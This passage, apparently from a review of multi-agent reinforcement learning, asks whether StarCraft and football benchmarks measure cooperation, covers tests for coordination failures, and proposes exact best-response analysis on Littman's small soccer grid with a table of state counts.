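Researchers have since questioned whether these benchmarks measure cooperation. Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, point out that StarCraft and football reward skills such as surviving attacks and tackling, which matter little in purely cooperative tasks. On tasks without opponents, such as pushing a heavy box together, many algorithms that had led on StarCraft and football did worse than standard methods. The study did not test IPPO, so its results are evidence about the benchmarks, not about independent learning.

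StarCraft results remain mixed. *SMACv2* (2022) introduced a harder version of the StarCraft benchmark, on which a policy that ignores what its units see cannot learn to play well. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested IPPO and MAPPO on both versions and found them competitive on most tasks but weaker on some.

When players' interests only partly agree, whether independent or centrally trained learners do better depends on the game. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) compared seven independent algorithms with nine centrally trained ones. The independent learners matched or beat the others in games that reward sustained reciprocity, while the centrally trained ones did better where players had to coordinate or prevent free-riding. The independent group includes LOLA, which models the opponent's learning, so not every algorithm in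 it ignores the other learners.

Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, test agents for coordination failures after training. They define these as failures caused by incompatible choices, even though each agent takes the action it values most. Agents with a shared reward should expect about the same total reward from the same state, so a large difference between their highest Q-values is a warning sign. If one agent's highest Q-value is 100 and another's is 20, at least one of these estimates is wrong.

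They used this sign to choose starting states for tests in four environments, with independent Q-learners and with agents sharing a network. In most configurations, testing from these states found more low-reward episodes than random or evolutionary search did. They counted episodes with unusually low reward as failures, but one agent playing badly can also cause low reward.

The warning sign would not appear in the failures that have been the main concern in common-payoff games. Attackers stuck at (dribble, stay) both correctly expect 0.3, so their values agree. The values of agents from separate runs of Boutilier's game also agree, even when the agents choose different actions.

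Studies of language-model agents add little here because in many of them the models do not learn from the game. For example, *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found that copies of one model often coordinated well in pairs but poorly in teams, and *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents often failed to agree on a convention.

### Soccer as a testbed

The main advantage of Littman's small grid is that a computer can find the exact best response to a frozen policy instead of estimating it by training a challenger. But even an exact test on this grid cannot measure coordination.

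Larger versions add team-mates, partial views of the pitch and roles that players have to work out, but they are too large for the exact test. In Google Research Football, a team with ten outfield players and 19 actions each has about six trillion joint actions at every step, so no one can compute its best response. Researchers also add shaped rewards, shared networks and selection between learners to make training work, so it is harder to credit a success to independent learning.

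A fixed opponent turns the match into a common-payoff game, which isolates cooperation. But the win rate can show whether the team has settled on an inferior equilibrium only if the best joint policy's win rate is known. A team that wins 53% of its matches could be close to that rate or far below it.

On a small grid, one can. Keeping Littman's 4 × 5 pitch and counting positions and possession as before gives the following sizes.

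| Players | States | Entries needed to compute one side's best joint reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 against 1 | 760 | 3,800 |
| 2 against 1 | 20,520 | 513,000 for the pair, 102,600 for the single player |
| 2 against 2 | 465,120 | 11,628,000 |

All of these fit easily in a computer's memory. With two attackers and a fixed defender, one could compute the best joint policy and compare its value with what two independent learners achieve. If the learners fell short, solving one more MDP per attacker would show whether they were at an inferior or a false equilibrium. Freezing the attackers' policies and solving the defender's MDP would then measure how exploitable the attackers are, separately from how well they cooperate.
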